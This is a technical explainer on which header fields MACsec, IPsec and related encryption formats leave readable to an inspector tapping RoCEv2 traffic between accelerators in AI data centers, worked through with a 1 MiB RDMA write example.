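# What MACsec, IPsec and PSP encryption leave readable on AI cluster networks

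## What does an unencrypted packet on an AI cluster network reveal?

Training or serving a large AI model takes many accelerators, which are GPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic. Accelerators in different servers exchange data over a network, often Ethernet. Network cards and switches can encrypt this traffic in several ways. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, usually between the two ends of one cable. IPsec encrypts packets between two machines or gateways on an IP network. PSP is a packet format that Google designed for network cards in large data centers. Each encrypts a different part of the packet, and anyone with access to the cable can still read the rest.

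Here, the packets are read by an inspector, who checks whether a data center's operator keeps to an agreement on AI and who does not hold the encryption keys. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) describes one scheme for such checks. The operator declares what the cluster runs, including code, data and models. Taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, timestamp and sign the packet headers together with a hash (a short fingerprint) of each payload. The operator keeps the payloads. Later the inspector compares the log with the declaration, and can challenge the operator to produce the contents behind a given hash. Operators rarely store old headers, so nobody could later recompute a hash of the whole packet. The tap therefore has to use the packet format to find where the headers stop and the payload starts, even if the inspector never looks at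 a payload. Otherwise, the inspector has to store the headers too.

Data centers have two kinds of traffic. "North-south" traffic passes between the data center and the outside world, which includes users' prompts, the model's answers and administrators' logins. "East-west" traffic stays inside, and in an AI cluster most of it runs between accelerators, with some to and from storage. North-south taps could in principle be enough for an inspector, since every instruction and result has to cross the edge of the building, but an operator could hide information in header fields or packet timing. For this reason, nacicankaya treats east-west taps as defense in depth. A secret training run spread over many servers has to send its gradients, the corrections that training applies to a model, across the cables between them. East-west taps cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5% of the data center's price, compared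 with less than 0.01% for taps at the edge. Everything below concerns the east-west traffic between accelerators.

### RDMA and queue pairs

Accelerators in different servers mostly communicate by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one network card writes straight into the memory of another machine without involving the processors. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) identifies RoCEv2, in its "Reliable Connection" mode, as the dominant open standard for RDMA in production AI clusters. The InfiniBand Trade Association (2014) released RoCEv2 in September 2014. It carries the transport protocol of InfiniBand, a separate network technology, inside ordinary UDP packets, which any IP router can forward.

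RoCEv2 itself encrypts nothing. RDMA also bypasses the operating system's kernel, so the usual software encryption (TLS, or IPsec in the kernel) does not protect the data. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) makes this point with the example of the KV cache, the working state that a language model builds up while reading a prompt. The cache crosses the network unencrypted when one server reads the prompt and another writes the answer. Because of the bypass, capture software running on the server also cannot record RDMA traffic in the usual way, and Intel (2025) directs users of its network cards to mirror a switch port or put an analyzer into the line.

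The endpoint of an RDMA connection is a queue pair (QP), which consists of a send queue and a receive queue and is identified by a 24-bit number. Before using RDMA, the two programs must exchange their queue-pair numbers, network addresses, starting sequence numbers, and the address and access key of the memory they want to use. In Inavolu and Hasan's walkthrough, they do this over a plain TCP connection. After that, a program only places a request in its send queue. The network card fetches the data from memory, cuts it into packets no larger than the path's maximum transmission unit (MTU), and numbers them in sequence, as *OpenRDMA* (2026) describes for its own hardware design. The RoCEv2 payload is at most 4,096 bytes per packet, according to *Beyond UDP* (2026), so larger transfers always span several packets.

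### The packet from front to back

A frame starts with the Ethernet header, which contains a 6-byte destination MAC address, a 6-byte source MAC address and a 2-byte EtherType that identifies the next header. The MAC addresses identify only the network ports at either end of the current hop. In the GPU cluster that Juniper's *Type 5 EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Implementation* documents, the first switch replaces the Ethernet header with a new one that has the switch's own address as the source. An inspector on a cable between two switches therefore sees the switches' addresses. Some frames also have a 4-byte VLAN tag, which includes a 12-bit virtual-network number and a 3-bit priority.

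The IP header comes next and takes up 20 bytes in IPv4 and 40 in IPv6. Its source and destination addresses normally stay the same from sender to receiver. In Juniper's cluster, every GPU has its own IPv6 address, so an inspector with a hardware inventory can match a pair of addresses to a pair of accelerators. The cluster keeps tenants apart with VXLAN, in which the first switch wraps packets bound for other switches in another set of headers. The outer IP header then holds the addresses of the two edge switches, and the original, inner header holds the GPUs' addresses. Without encryption, an inspector can read both headers.

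Three smaller IP fields are also readable. A 16-bit length field gives the packet's size. The 6-bit DSCP field assigns the packet to a traffic class, which switches use to prioritize packets. The 2-bit ECN field records congestion. A congested switch sets it to binary 11, the receiving card answers with a congestion notification packet, and the sender slows down, as *Implementation of PFC and RCM for RoCEv2 Simulation in OMNeT++* (2015) explains. Anyone who can read these bits can tell which connections are congested.

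The 8-byte UDP header has four equal fields: source port, destination port, length and checksum. The destination port is always 4791, which is how a switch or a tap recognizes RoCEv2.

InfiniBand's own header, the base transport header (BTH), follows the UDP header. It is 12 bytes long and present in every packet. Debian's *IB(3)*, a manual page that restates the InfiniBand specification, lists its contents. The first byte is the operation code, in which the top three bits give the type of connection and the other five give the operation. The table in O'Reilly's *RC Message Transfer Primer* lists separate operation codes for a write's first packet (00110), middle packets (00111) and last packet (01000), and for a write that fits into a single packet (01010), so the code marks where each message begins and ends. The next fields are a byte of flags and a 16-bit partition key, which identifies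 the packet's logical group. The fields that matter most for following a conversation are a 24-bit destination queue pair, a bit that requests an acknowledgement, and a 24-bit packet sequence number (PSN). These widths are from DPDK's *rte_ib.h*, a source file in a widely used packet-processing library.

The BTH holds no source queue pair, so an inspector who sees one direction of a connection learns only the receiver's queue pair number, and has to match it with the packets coming back to find the sender's. The sequence number wraps after 16,777,216 packets. At 4,096 bytes each, that is 64 GiB, or about 1.4 seconds of one connection running at 400 Gb/s.

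The first packet of a write also has a 16-byte RDMA extended transport header (RETH). It contains the 8-byte memory address where the data should be written, the 4-byte remote key that authorizes access to that memory, and the 4-byte total length of the data across all packets in the write. Middle and last packets have no RETH.

Packets in the other direction acknowledge the data. Each has a BTH followed by a 4-byte acknowledgement header (AETH). One byte of the AETH indicates success or the type of failure, and the other three hold the number of the last message the receiver completed. An inspector can count completed messages from those three bytes alone.

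The payload follows the headers, and two 4-byte checksums end the frame. The invariant CRC (ICRC) covers the parts of the packet that should not change in transit, and the Ethernet frame check sequence covers the frame on a single hop. Neither uses a secret, so they detect only accidental damage, and someone who alters a packet on purpose can recompute both. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) puts the total overhead at 66 bytes per packet, including 22 for Ethernet. Those 22 bytes would fit a frame with a VLAN tag; without one, the Ethernet header and frame check sequence take 18.

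### The source port as an entropy field

A cluster's fabric, its network of switches and cables, offers many equally short paths between two servers, and a switch has to choose one for each packet. The usual method, equal-cost multipath (ECMP), hashes the packet's 5-tuple: source and destination address, source and destination port, and protocol number. Packets with the same 5-tuple take the same path and so arrive in order.

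Between two given network cards, RoCEv2 fixes every one of the five values except the source port. Senders therefore use the source port as an entropy field, a readable value that varies the hash between connections. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* calls it an "opaque flow ID". The value need not mean anything, but sometimes it does. *RoCE v2.0 Entropy* (Rosenbaum, 2020), a proposal for Linux, derives it from the queue-pair numbers when the application supplies no value of its own. The driver multiplies the source and destination numbers, folds the product down to 20 bits and then to 14, and places the result in the range from 49152 to 65535. For queue pairs 280 and 275, the product is 77,000 and the source port is 60620. Both directions of the connection get the same port because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and this helps an inspector match data with acknowledgements. The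 port alone doesn't reveal which queue pairs produced it, since 14 bits can't identify two 24-bit numbers and very many pairs lead to port 60620.

So several queue pairs can share a 5-tuple. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Where's the procedure of packing network protocol header in RoCE v2?*, a user captured traffic from 10 queue pairs and found that they all used one source port; 100 queue pairs used three. A reply explained that a card supports up to 16 million queue pairs while UDP has only about 64,000 ports, so groups of queue pairs share one. Another reply mentioned a bug in how the driver generated ports. After an update, two queue pairs had two ports and five had five, but larger numbers still had fewer ports than queue pairs. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if drivers picked at random from 16,384 ports, at least two of ten queue pairs would share a port only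 about 0.3% of the time. These were informal tests on old drivers, so they are good evidence that sharing happens but not of how often. Sharing is still a problem in newer work. *ScaleAcross* (2026) divides the port range of a software version of RoCE into four bins and distributes queue pairs among them to make connections between the same two GPUs less likely to have identical 5-tuples.

When connections share a 5-tuple, large flows pile up on one path while other paths sit idle. One remedy is to include more of the packet in the switches' hash. Meta (2024) configured its switches to add the destination queue pair, and Juniper's *Queue-Pair Hashing for RDMA Flows* describes the same feature for Juniper equipment. An inspector who counts 5-tuples will also undercount connections. The destination queue pair in the BTH distinguishes them, which makes it one of the more valuable fields that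 encryption can hide. Once it is hidden, switches can't use it for hashing.

Sohan and colleagues' paper is about MRC, a newer protocol that extends RoCEv2. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that MRC runs in the largest training clusters of OpenAI and Microsoft. An MRC sender spreads a 32-bit entropy value over the UDP source port and the IPv6 flow label and changes it with every packet, typically rotating through 128 to 256 values per queue pair. A single connection therefore has a hundred or more 5-tuples, so counting 5-tuples would overcount connections. MRC also repeats the RETH in every packet so that the receiver can store packets in whatever order they arrive. Meta (2026) published the specification of its own transport, MetaRoCE, in August. Plain RoCEv2 remains the natural reference point because MRC keeps most of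 its layout.

### Encrypted, authenticated only, or neither

Encryption on these networks is generally authenticated encryption, which hides data and detects changes to it. The most common algorithm, AES-GCM, combines two mechanisms that use the same secret key K.

The first does the hiding. AES turns any 16-byte block into another block that looks random to everyone without the key. The sender takes a nonce N, a value that it must never use twice with the same key, appends a counter, and runs AES on the result. Repeating this with the counter at 2, 3, 4 and so on produces a stream of random-looking bytes, which the sender combines with the plaintext by exclusive-or (⊕), bit by bit:

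C₁ = P₁ ⊕ AES_K(N, 2), C₂ = P₂ ⊕ AES_K(N, 3), …

The receiver generates the same keystream and applies it to the ciphertext to restore the plaintext. If the data ends partway through a block, the sender discards the rest of that block's keystream, so the ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. AES-GCM therefore does not hide the data's length from an inspector.

The second mechanism computes a tag, usually 16 bytes, called the integrity check value (ICV) in the packet formats. It computes the tag from the ciphertext and, optionally, "additional data" that the sender wants to authenticate but leave readable. The algorithm treats the blocks of this input as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret point derived from K, and masks the result with AES_K(N, 1). The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the tags differ.

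A field in a protected packet can be in one of three states. If the sender encrypts it, an inspector without the key sees random-looking bytes of the same length. If the sender only authenticates it, as additional data, the inspector can still read it, but the receiver will detect any change made on the way. If the sender does neither, the inspector can read the field and any switch can rewrite it without the receiver noticing. When the protection spans several hops, the sender must leave some fields, such as MAC addresses, in this last state because the switches in between need to change them.

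An authenticated header gives an inspector less assurance than the term suggests. Checking the authentication tag requires the same key used to make it, and the operator has that key, so it can compute a valid tag for any header, true or false.

Encryption also adds a readable value to each packet. The receiver needs the nonce to decrypt, so MACsec, IPsec and PSP packets all carry it unencrypted, or enough of it for the receiver to work out the rest. Plain RoCEv2 packets have no such value. Senders normally count upwards to avoid reusing a nonce, which would be a serious leak because the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts would equal that of the two plaintexts.

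### A 1 MiB write in plaintext

A single transfer will serve as the example for comparing the encryption formats. One accelerator's network card writes 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) into another accelerator's memory. With a RoCE MTU of 4,096 bytes, this takes 256 data packets. In this example, the cards use IPv4 without VLAN tags, the queue pairs are again 280 at the sender and 275 at the receiver, the driver follows Rosenbaum's formula, and the sequence numbers start at 5,000.

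| Field | Packet 1 | Packets 2 to 255 | Packet 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 total length | 4,156 | 4,140 | 4,140 |
| UDP ports, source and destination | 60620, 4791 | 60620, 4791 | 60620, 4791 |
| UDP length | 4,136 | 4,120 | 4,120 |
| BTH operation | RDMA Write First | RDMA Write Middle | RDMA Write Last |
| BTH destination queue pair | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| BTH sequence number | 5,000 | 5,001 to 5,254 | 5,255 |
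| RETH length | 1,048,576 | no RETH | no RETH |
| Payload, bytes | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Whole Ethernet frame, bytes | 4,174 | 4,158 | 4,158 |

An inspector can read the size of the whole transfer from its first frame. At 400 Gb/s, that frame passes the tap in under a tenth of a microsecond, while the complete write takes about 21 microseconds. The same frame shows which two cards are communicating, that the operation is a write, where in the receiver's memory the data will go, and the key that permits the write. Reading this takes no special skill, because the free capture program Wireshark decodes the RETH's address, key and length.

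The inspector can check the first packet against the other 255. The sequence numbers run without a gap, the payloads add up to the announced length, and the last packet has the operation code for the end of a write. The receiver's acknowledgements are addressed to queue pair 280, the sender's queue pair, which the data packets did not identify, so the inspector now knows both ends of the connection. Each acknowledgement is a 66-byte frame with a message counter, which goes up by one when the write is complete.

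Only the first packet of this write has the memory address, the key and the total length. Capturing everything on the accelerator network is expensive, and nacicankaya expects taps there to rely on random sampling. A tap that keeps one packet in a hundred at random will miss that first packet 99 times out of 100. The packets it keeps will still show the queue pair and their position in the sequence. Under MRC, the tap would lose less, since every data packet has the address and key.

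The payload is also readable. If the accelerators are exchanging 16-bit numbers, the 1 MiB holds 524,288 of them, and the inspector can copy every one. But the RoCEv2 headers don't show whether the numbers are gradients, activations or part of a KV cache, what format they are in, which layer of the model they belong to, or which job produced them. To learn this, the inspector has to compare the data with the operator's declaration, for instance by rerunning part of the declared computation and looking for the same numbers.

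## What does MACsec leave readable on a cable?

MACsec, defined in IEEE 802.1AE (2018), protects traffic between two ports that share a key, normally the ports at either end of one cable. In its normal mode, it encrypts everything after the MAC addresses in the original frame. An inspector who taps the cable therefore cannot read the IP addresses, UDP ports or RDMA headers. The inspector can still read the two MAC addresses and a short tag containing a counter, and can record each frame's size and arrival time.

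### The MACsec frame

The sending port leaves the two MAC addresses at the front, puts a tag called the SecTAG behind them, encrypts the rest and appends the ICV. For one of the middle packets of the 1 MiB write, the result looks like this:

| Part of the frame | Bytes | To an inspector without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and source MAC address | 12 | Readable, authenticated |
| SecTAG: EtherType 88-E5 | 2 | Readable, authenticated |
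| SecTAG: six flags and association number | 1 | Readable, authenticated |
| SecTAG: short length | 1 | Readable, authenticated |
| SecTAG: packet number | 4 | Readable, authenticated |
| SecTAG: secure channel identifier (optional) | 0 or 8 | Readable, authenticated |
| Original EtherType and the IP packet | 4,142 | Encrypted |
| ICV | 16 | Random-looking |
| Ethernet frame check sequence | 4 | Readable, no protection |

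MACsec increases the frame from 4,158 bytes to 4,182, or to 4,190 with the channel identifier. The encrypted part begins with the original EtherType, so an inspector can't tell whether a frame holds an IP packet or see the port number, 4791, that would identify RoCEv2.

Two of the flags show whether the sender encrypted the data or only authenticated it. Every device that conforms to the standard must support authentication without encryption, and IEEE designed the flags so that network analyzers without the key can recognize such frames and read them. If an operator ran MACsec in this mode, an inspector could read the whole packet, including the payload.

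The two-bit association number identifies which of up to four security associations the frame belongs to. Each association has its own key, so the number changes whenever the sender moves to a new key, and an inspector can see when the key changes. The short length field holds the size of the encrypted part if that is under 48 bytes, and zero otherwise. Receivers need it because Ethernet pads very short frames. Even a RoCEv2 acknowledgement has 50 bytes in the encrypted part, so the field is zero in almost all RDMA traffic.

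The packet number is the most informative field. The sender raises it by one for every frame it sends under a key, whichever connection the frame belongs to. Suppose a tap keeps one frame in a hundred at random, and two successive frames it keeps are numbered 70,000 and 70,130. The inspector then knows that the sender numbered 129 frames in between, and can multiply by the average size of the sampled frames to estimate how much data crossed the cable. If the tap is supposed to capture every frame, a missing number means that the tap lost a frame or the sender skipped a number. Receivers accept gaps because frames do get lost, so the protocol doesn't stop a sender from skipping numbers on purpose. The counter also doesn't show which frames belong to the same connection, so the 1 MiB write raises it by 256, just as 256 unrelated packets would.

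The secure channel identifier consists of a MAC address belonging to the sender and a 16-bit port number. A cable between two ports normally has only one possible sender in each direction, so by default the sender leaves the identifier out. If a port runs several channels in parallel, up to eight with one for each priority class, it has to include the identifier, and the top four bits of the port number give the class. An inspector could then recover a little of the information in the encrypted DSCP field. The standard includes these parallel channels mainly for networks that reorder frames of different priority, so they are probably rare on direct cables inside a cluster.

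The MACsec standard encrypts the VLAN tag, so the inspector can't read its network number or priority. *MACsec Enhanced* (Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by engineers at Nokia, Broadcom and several telecom companies, reports that some equipment leaves the tag outside the encrypted part, readable and unauthenticated, so that switches along the way can forward frames by VLAN. IEEE specifies something similar for encryption boxes between a customer and a carrier's network. Some of these boxes encrypt the original tag and put a second tag with the same network number in front of the SecTAG for the carrier to use. An accelerator fabric inside one building has little need for a readable tag, but a link between two data centers over a carrier's network might need one.

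The two ports also exchange frames to agree on keys, using a protocol called MACsec Key Agreement (MKA). MACsec does not protect these frames, which have their own EtherType. A frame that distributes a new key contains the encrypted key and the channel identifiers of the ports that will use it. The ports also advertise which cipher suites (combinations of algorithm and settings) they support (Seaman, 2026, *MAC Data Security*). An inspector can use these frames to log which ports take part on each cable and when they receive new keys, but none of this information concerns the workload.

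### MAC addresses on a routed fabric

On a routed fabric, the MAC addresses have limited value because they don't identify the two servers that are communicating. Each switch on the way writes its own exit port's address as the source and the address of the next device's port as the destination.

Suppose the 1 MiB write crosses three switches: the sending server's switch, one in the middle of the fabric, and the receiving server's switch. The packets travel over four cables and have a different pair of MAC addresses on each. On the first cable, the addresses belong to the sending network card and the first switch. On the second and third, both belong to switches. The receiving card's address appears only on the last cable, so no cable carries both servers' MAC addresses.

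An inspector who installed the tap already knows which two ports the cable connects, so the MAC addresses add almost nothing, though they might reveal that somebody has moved a cable. Large AI fabrics such as the one Juniper documents route traffic. The addresses would reveal more if the switches only bridged frames, because they would then stay unchanged from end to end and identify the sending and receiving cards on every cable, even with MACsec on.

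### Plaintext inside every switch

A switch must read a packet's IP header to route it, so MACsec has to end at every switch port. The entry port checks the ICV and decrypts the frame. The switch then routes the packet as it would on an unencrypted network, and the exit port encrypts the frame again with the outgoing cable's key and the next number from that cable's counter.

In the example, the operator's equipment encrypts the write four times with four different keys, and the complete packet exists in plaintext inside each of the three switches. Each ICV covers only one cable, so a switch could change the packet between decryption and encryption and compute a new ICV that the next port would accept. IEEE notes that MACsec alone does not secure a network of several links, because the network's security also depends on the devices that connect them.

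Bidgoli and colleagues object to this because of the cost, since every router on the path must support MACsec, and because someone could mirror traffic to an unsecured port while the router holds it unencrypted. An inspector could use the same kind of mirroring. A mirror port that copies packets between decryption and encryption would provide everything that an unencrypted cable would, including the queue pairs and the payload. That may be far more than an operator is willing to share, and the inspector would have to rely on the operator's own switch to make the copy.

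Operators can also turn MACsec on for one cable at a time, which IEEE lists as a design requirement so that networks can adopt it gradually. The same packet may therefore be encrypted between two switches and unencrypted on the cable to the server, or the other way round. An inspector can tell whether a frame is encrypted from its first EtherType.

### Confidentiality offsets of 30 and 50 bytes

MACsec has a setting called the confidentiality offset that would leave some of the headers readable to a cable tap. The offset can be 0, 30 or 50 bytes. The sender authenticates that many bytes after the SecTAG but doesn't encrypt them, so an offset of 0 means full encryption. IEEE introduced the option in 2006 for early MACsec hardware that had to read the IP header before decryption to determine where to store a frame.

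The offset is counted from the first byte after the SecTAG, which is normally the start of the original 2-byte EtherType. In an IPv4 packet without options, an offset of 30 exposes exactly the EtherType, the 20-byte IP header and the 8-byte UDP header. An offset of 50 also exposes the 12-byte BTH and the eight bytes after it. A VLAN tag inside the protected part takes up the first four bytes of the offset, so four fewer bytes of the headers behind it are readable. If the equipment has moved the tag in front of the SecTAG, it doesn't count towards the offset.

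| Packet | Readable part ends, offset 30 | Readable part ends, offset 50 |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | After the UDP header | 8 bytes after the BTH |
| IPv4 with VLAN tag | After the two UDP ports | 4 bytes after the BTH |
| IPv6 | 4 bytes into the destination address | After the UDP header |
| IPv6 with VLAN tag | After the source address | After the two UDP ports |
| VXLAN with outer IPv4 header | After the outer UDP header | After the inner MAC addresses |

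For the 1 MiB write over IPv4, an offset of 50 leaves queue pair 275, the operation code and the sequence number readable in all 256 packets. In the first packet, the next eight bytes are also readable and contain the memory address, which is the first field of the RETH. The remote key and total length follow it and stay encrypted, but an inspector can still get the total by adding up the payloads of the packets from "First" to "Last". The other 255 packets have no RETH, so their eight extra bytes are payload. If the data consists of 16-bit numbers, that exposes four numbers in each of these packets, or 1,020 of the 524,288 in the transfer.

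Acknowledgements are completely readable. The EtherType, IP header, UDP header, BTH, acknowledgement header and ICRC of an IPv4 acknowledgement add up to exactly 50 bytes, which leaves nothing to encrypt. The inspector can read every field, including the sender's queue pair and the message counter.

The same setting exposes much less in a cluster like Juniper's, where the GPUs have IPv6 addresses. The longer IP header takes up the 20 bytes that would otherwise include the BTH, so an inspector can read the addresses and the UDP source port but not the queue pair. On cables between switches, where that cluster adds VXLAN headers, an inspector can't read even the GPUs' IP addresses. With an outer IPv4 header, the readable part would end after the inner MAC addresses, just before the inner IP header. It would still include the VXLAN header, which contains the number of the tenant's virtual network.

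The ports set the offset during key agreement, so the frame has no field for it. An inspector can still recognize an offset because every IPv4 frame then has the bytes 08-00 right after the SecTAG, followed by a well-formed IP header, whereas those bytes look random under full encryption.

### Why fast links use extended packet numbers

Only MACsec's two older cipher suites, GCM-AES-128 and GCM-AES-256, allow the offset. IEEE rules it out for the two newer suites, which use extended packet numbering (XPN). This affects AI clusters because XPN is the natural choice at their speeds.

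The older suites build the nonce from the 64-bit channel identifier and the 32-bit packet number. The identifier stays the same, so the ports need a new key before the packet number runs out, which happens after 2³² frames, or about 4.3 billion. A 4,182-byte frame takes up 4,202 bytes of time on the cable, including the 20 bytes of preamble and gap that Ethernet requires between frames. At 400 Gb/s:

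4,202 × 8 bits ÷ 400 Gb/s ≈ 84 nanoseconds per frame

2³² × 84 nanoseconds ≈ 361 seconds

With full-size frames, the counter lasts six minutes, or three at 800 Gb/s. Small frames use it up faster, and on a cable full of acknowledgements it would last about nine seconds. The key agreement protocol distributes a new key once three quarters of the counter is used, after about four and a half of the six minutes. If the new key comes too late, the port stops sending and receiving protected frames. In a training cluster, thousands of accelerators may be waiting for one another's data, so a stalled port could hold up the whole job.

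XPN doubles the packet number to 64 bits, which would last about 49,000 years at the same rate. The SecTAG stays the same size because the sender transmits only the lower 32 bits. The receiver tracks the upper 32 and works out when they have gone up by one. An inspector therefore sees the same 32-bit counter as before, but it returns to zero about every six minutes while the association number stays the same. With the older suites, the association number changes before the counter can return to zero. The counter is just as useful for counting frames, provided the tap samples often enough to notice each return to zero.

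Fast links don't strictly need XPN. IEEE describes it as a way to "ease the timeliness requirements" on key agreement at 100 Gb/s and above, and requires ports to cope with key changes as often as every 10 seconds. An operator willing to leave headers readable could in principle run a 400 Gb/s link on an older suite with an offset of 50 and a new key every four or five minutes, provided the hardware supported the offset, which is optional. Bidgoli and colleagues recommend XPN at 400 Gb/s, and most operators of such links would have no reason to choose anything else. XPN still permits authentication without encryption, so on a link using an XPN suite, someone tapping the cable can read either the whole packet or nothing after the SecTAG.

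### MACsec on RDMA network cards

MACsec can protect the cable between a server and its first switch only if the server's network card supports it. Inavolu and Hasan demonstrated this for RDMA at the Linux networking conference Netdev in July 2026, using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with processors of their own. RDMA bypasses the kernel's encryption, but its packets still leave through the card's port. If the MACsec hardware is at that port, it encrypts them along with all other traffic, and the application doesn't need to change.

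In Inavolu and Hasan's setup, a software version of RoCE running on the DPU builds the packets, and a hardware block encrypts them just before they leave the port. This is good evidence that MACsec and RDMA can be stacked this way, but weaker evidence about performance on the RDMA hardware that large clusters use, because the setup builds its packets in software.

Much of Inavolu and Hasan's talk is about scheduling. In a large cluster, some servers may have MACsec on their RDMA ports and others not. Inavolu and Hasan expose this information to Kubernetes, the software many operators use to assign jobs to servers, so that a job can request a server with both RDMA and MACsec. They describe keeping the advertised capability consistent with what actually happens to the packets as a challenge. A tap on the server's cable would show whether MACsec is protecting the traffic, since only protected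 frames have EtherType 88-E5.

If cards like these become common, an inspector can no longer count on finding plaintext on the cables between a server and its switch. Those cables are otherwise the easiest place to match traffic to a particular accelerator.

### Proposals to keep packets encrypted from end to end

Bidgoli and colleagues propose using MACsec encryption hardware across many hops by moving the SecTAG from behind the MAC addresses to behind the IP header. In networks that use MPLS, which carriers often use to forward packets by short labels instead of IP addresses, the SecTAG would go behind the labels. Routers could then forward the packet without decrypting it. Everything in front of the SecTAG would be readable. It would also be unauthenticated, because routers have to change the MAC addresses and labels on the way. The white paper reports that its contributors have verified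 most of the changes in existing networks.

If an operator used this on a RoCEv2 fabric, a cable tap would also reveal the sender's and receiver's IP addresses, the packet length, the traffic class and the congestion bits. The switches in between would no longer decrypt anything, so their mirror ports would no longer show the rest of the packet. Encryption would also cover the UDP header, including the source port that serves as the entropy field. With IPv6, the flow label in the IP header could serve that purpose instead. The paper by Bidgoli and colleagues is aimed at carriers and doesn't mention AI clusters.

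Their scheme would also make the SecTAG more informative. A single flow can leave a router through several ports, each with its own encryption engine, and no two engines may use the same packet number with the same key. Bidgoli and colleagues estimate that software has only about five seconds to synchronize the engines at 400 Gb/s. They suggest putting a full 64-bit packet number in the SecTAG and reserving its top bits for the engine's number. An inspector could then see which engine encrypted each packet. The channel identifier would become compulsory and identify the individual flow. Key agreement would run in UDP packets across the whole network, so a tap anywhere on the path could record it and the addresses of the routers at both ends.

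Seaman, who edits the MACsec standard, made a more general proposal in May 2026, called "MAC Data Security". It keeps every SecTAG field except the EtherType and allows any transport protocol to carry them. The transport determines what goes in front of these fields, and none of that is cryptographically protected, so how much an inspector could read would vary by transport. Seaman's simpler solution to the problem of several engines is to give each port its own channel identifier. The identifier is part of the nonce, so two ports can safely use the same packet number. He also wants a separate standard, which would leave MACsec unchanged.

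These are early proposals. The agenda in IEEE 802.1's *July 2026 Plenary Session* (2026) includes a request to draft a project authorization for MAC Data Security in September and submit it for approval in November. Such an authorization is only the start of work on a standard. A revision of MACsec is already under way, but IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AE-2018-Rev* (2025) describes it as maintenance. The revision incorporates corrections and a 2023 amendment on MAC privacy protection, which can disguise frame sizes.

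At least one proposal would leave an inspector less to read than MACsec does. A January 2026 contribution to IEEE 802 Nendica (2026), a group that explores ideas for future Ethernet standards, proposes encrypting the entire signal on links between data centers. Encryption would move down to the physical layer and into the optical modules that plug into switches. Someone tapping such a fiber would probably see neither MAC addresses nor packet numbers.

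## What do IPsec's transport and tunnel modes leave readable?

Every switch has to decrypt MACsec traffic because MACsec encrypts the IP header. IPsec leaves an IP header readable at the front of the packet, so switches can forward the packet without decrypting it, and the packet can stay encrypted from one network card to the other. An inspector sees the same readable headers from IP upwards on every cable along the path, and a mirror port inside a switch reveals nothing more than a cable tap does.

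IPsec's two modes differ in which IP addresses they leave readable. Transport mode leaves the original IP header readable, including the addresses of the sending and receiving servers. In tunnel mode, the sender encrypts that header too and puts a new, readable one in front, with the addresses of the two ends of the tunnel. Both modes hide the UDP ports and all the RDMA headers.

### The ESP packet

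Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, specifies the format that IPsec uses for encryption. The IP header in front has the protocol number 50, by which an inspector can recognize ESP. Behind it come a 4-byte security parameters index (SPI) and a 4-byte sequence number. With AES-GCM, the next 8 bytes are an initialization vector (IV), the part of the nonce that changes with every packet. The sender encrypts everything after that, adds a short encrypted trailer and appends the ICV. For one of the middle packets of the 1 MiB write over IPv4, the two modes look like this:

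| Part of the frame | Transport mode, bytes | Tunnel mode, bytes | To an inspector without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | 14 | Readable, no protection |
| Front IP header | 20, servers' addresses | 20, tunnel endpoints' addresses | Readable, no protection |
| SPI | 4 | 4 | Readable, authenticated |
| Sequence number | 4 | 4 | Readable, authenticated |
| IV | 8 | 8 | Readable, authenticated |
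| Original IP header | Already at the front | 20 | Encrypted |
| UDP header, BTH, payload, ICRC | 4,120 | 4,120 | Encrypted |
| ESP trailer | 4 | 4 | Encrypted |
| ICV | 16 | 16 | Random-looking |
| Ethernet frame check sequence | 4 | 4 | Readable, no protection |
| Whole frame | 4,194 | 4,214 | |

The inspector can no longer read source port 60620, queue pair 275, the operation code or the packet sequence number. It also can't read the memory address, remote key and total length in the first packet of the write. Destination port 4791 is also encrypted, so the readable headers don't distinguish RoCEv2 from any other traffic between the same machines. The front IP header still contains the packet's length, which closely follows the original length unless the operator adds extra padding.

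ESP leaves the Ethernet header alone, including any VLAN tag. An inspector can therefore read the virtual-network number that MACsec would have encrypted.

The trailer holds the padding, its length and the number of the first protocol inside the packet, which is 17 for UDP in transport mode. Kent requires every implementation to support ESP with authentication only, which leaves all of this readable. MACsec has flags for the equivalent setting, but ESP has none, because the two ends agree on the algorithms beforehand and don't repeat them in the packet. An inspector would therefore have to guess from the contents whether a packet is encrypted. That is easy enough on a RoCEv2 network, because the bytes 12-B7 (4791 in hexadecimal) would appear in the same place in every unencrypted data packet.

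### Servers' addresses and gateways' addresses

In a cluster like Juniper's, where every GPU has its own IPv6 address, transport mode between the network cards still lets an observer see every pair of GPUs that communicate and how much each sends to the other.

Tunnel mode hides which servers are communicating only if each end of the tunnel carries traffic for many servers. Suppose 64 servers sit behind a gateway at each end. The readable address pair is then the same for all 4,096 combinations of sender and receiver. Kent adds that enough traffic has to pass between the gateways to conceal the individual flows. If only one pair of servers is busy, all the tunnel's traffic belongs to that pair, and somebody who knows the job schedule could work out which pair it is.

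If each server's network card is the endpoint of its own tunnel, tunnel mode adds 20 bytes per packet compared with transport mode and hides almost nothing more about which machines communicate. The outer addresses may come from a different range than the inner ones, but each still belongs to exactly one card. An inspector with a hardware inventory can look up the card, and one with a tap on the cable to a server can see which outer address that server uses. If a card serves several virtual machines with their own addresses, the tunnel does hide which of them sent a packet.

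Inside an accelerator fabric, tunnels between cards seem more likely than shared gateways. A gateway for 64 cards at 400 Gb/s would have to encrypt 25.6 Tb/s, and the cables between the servers and the gateway would still carry plaintext. Gateways make more sense on links between buildings or data centers, which carry less traffic and which the operator trusts less.

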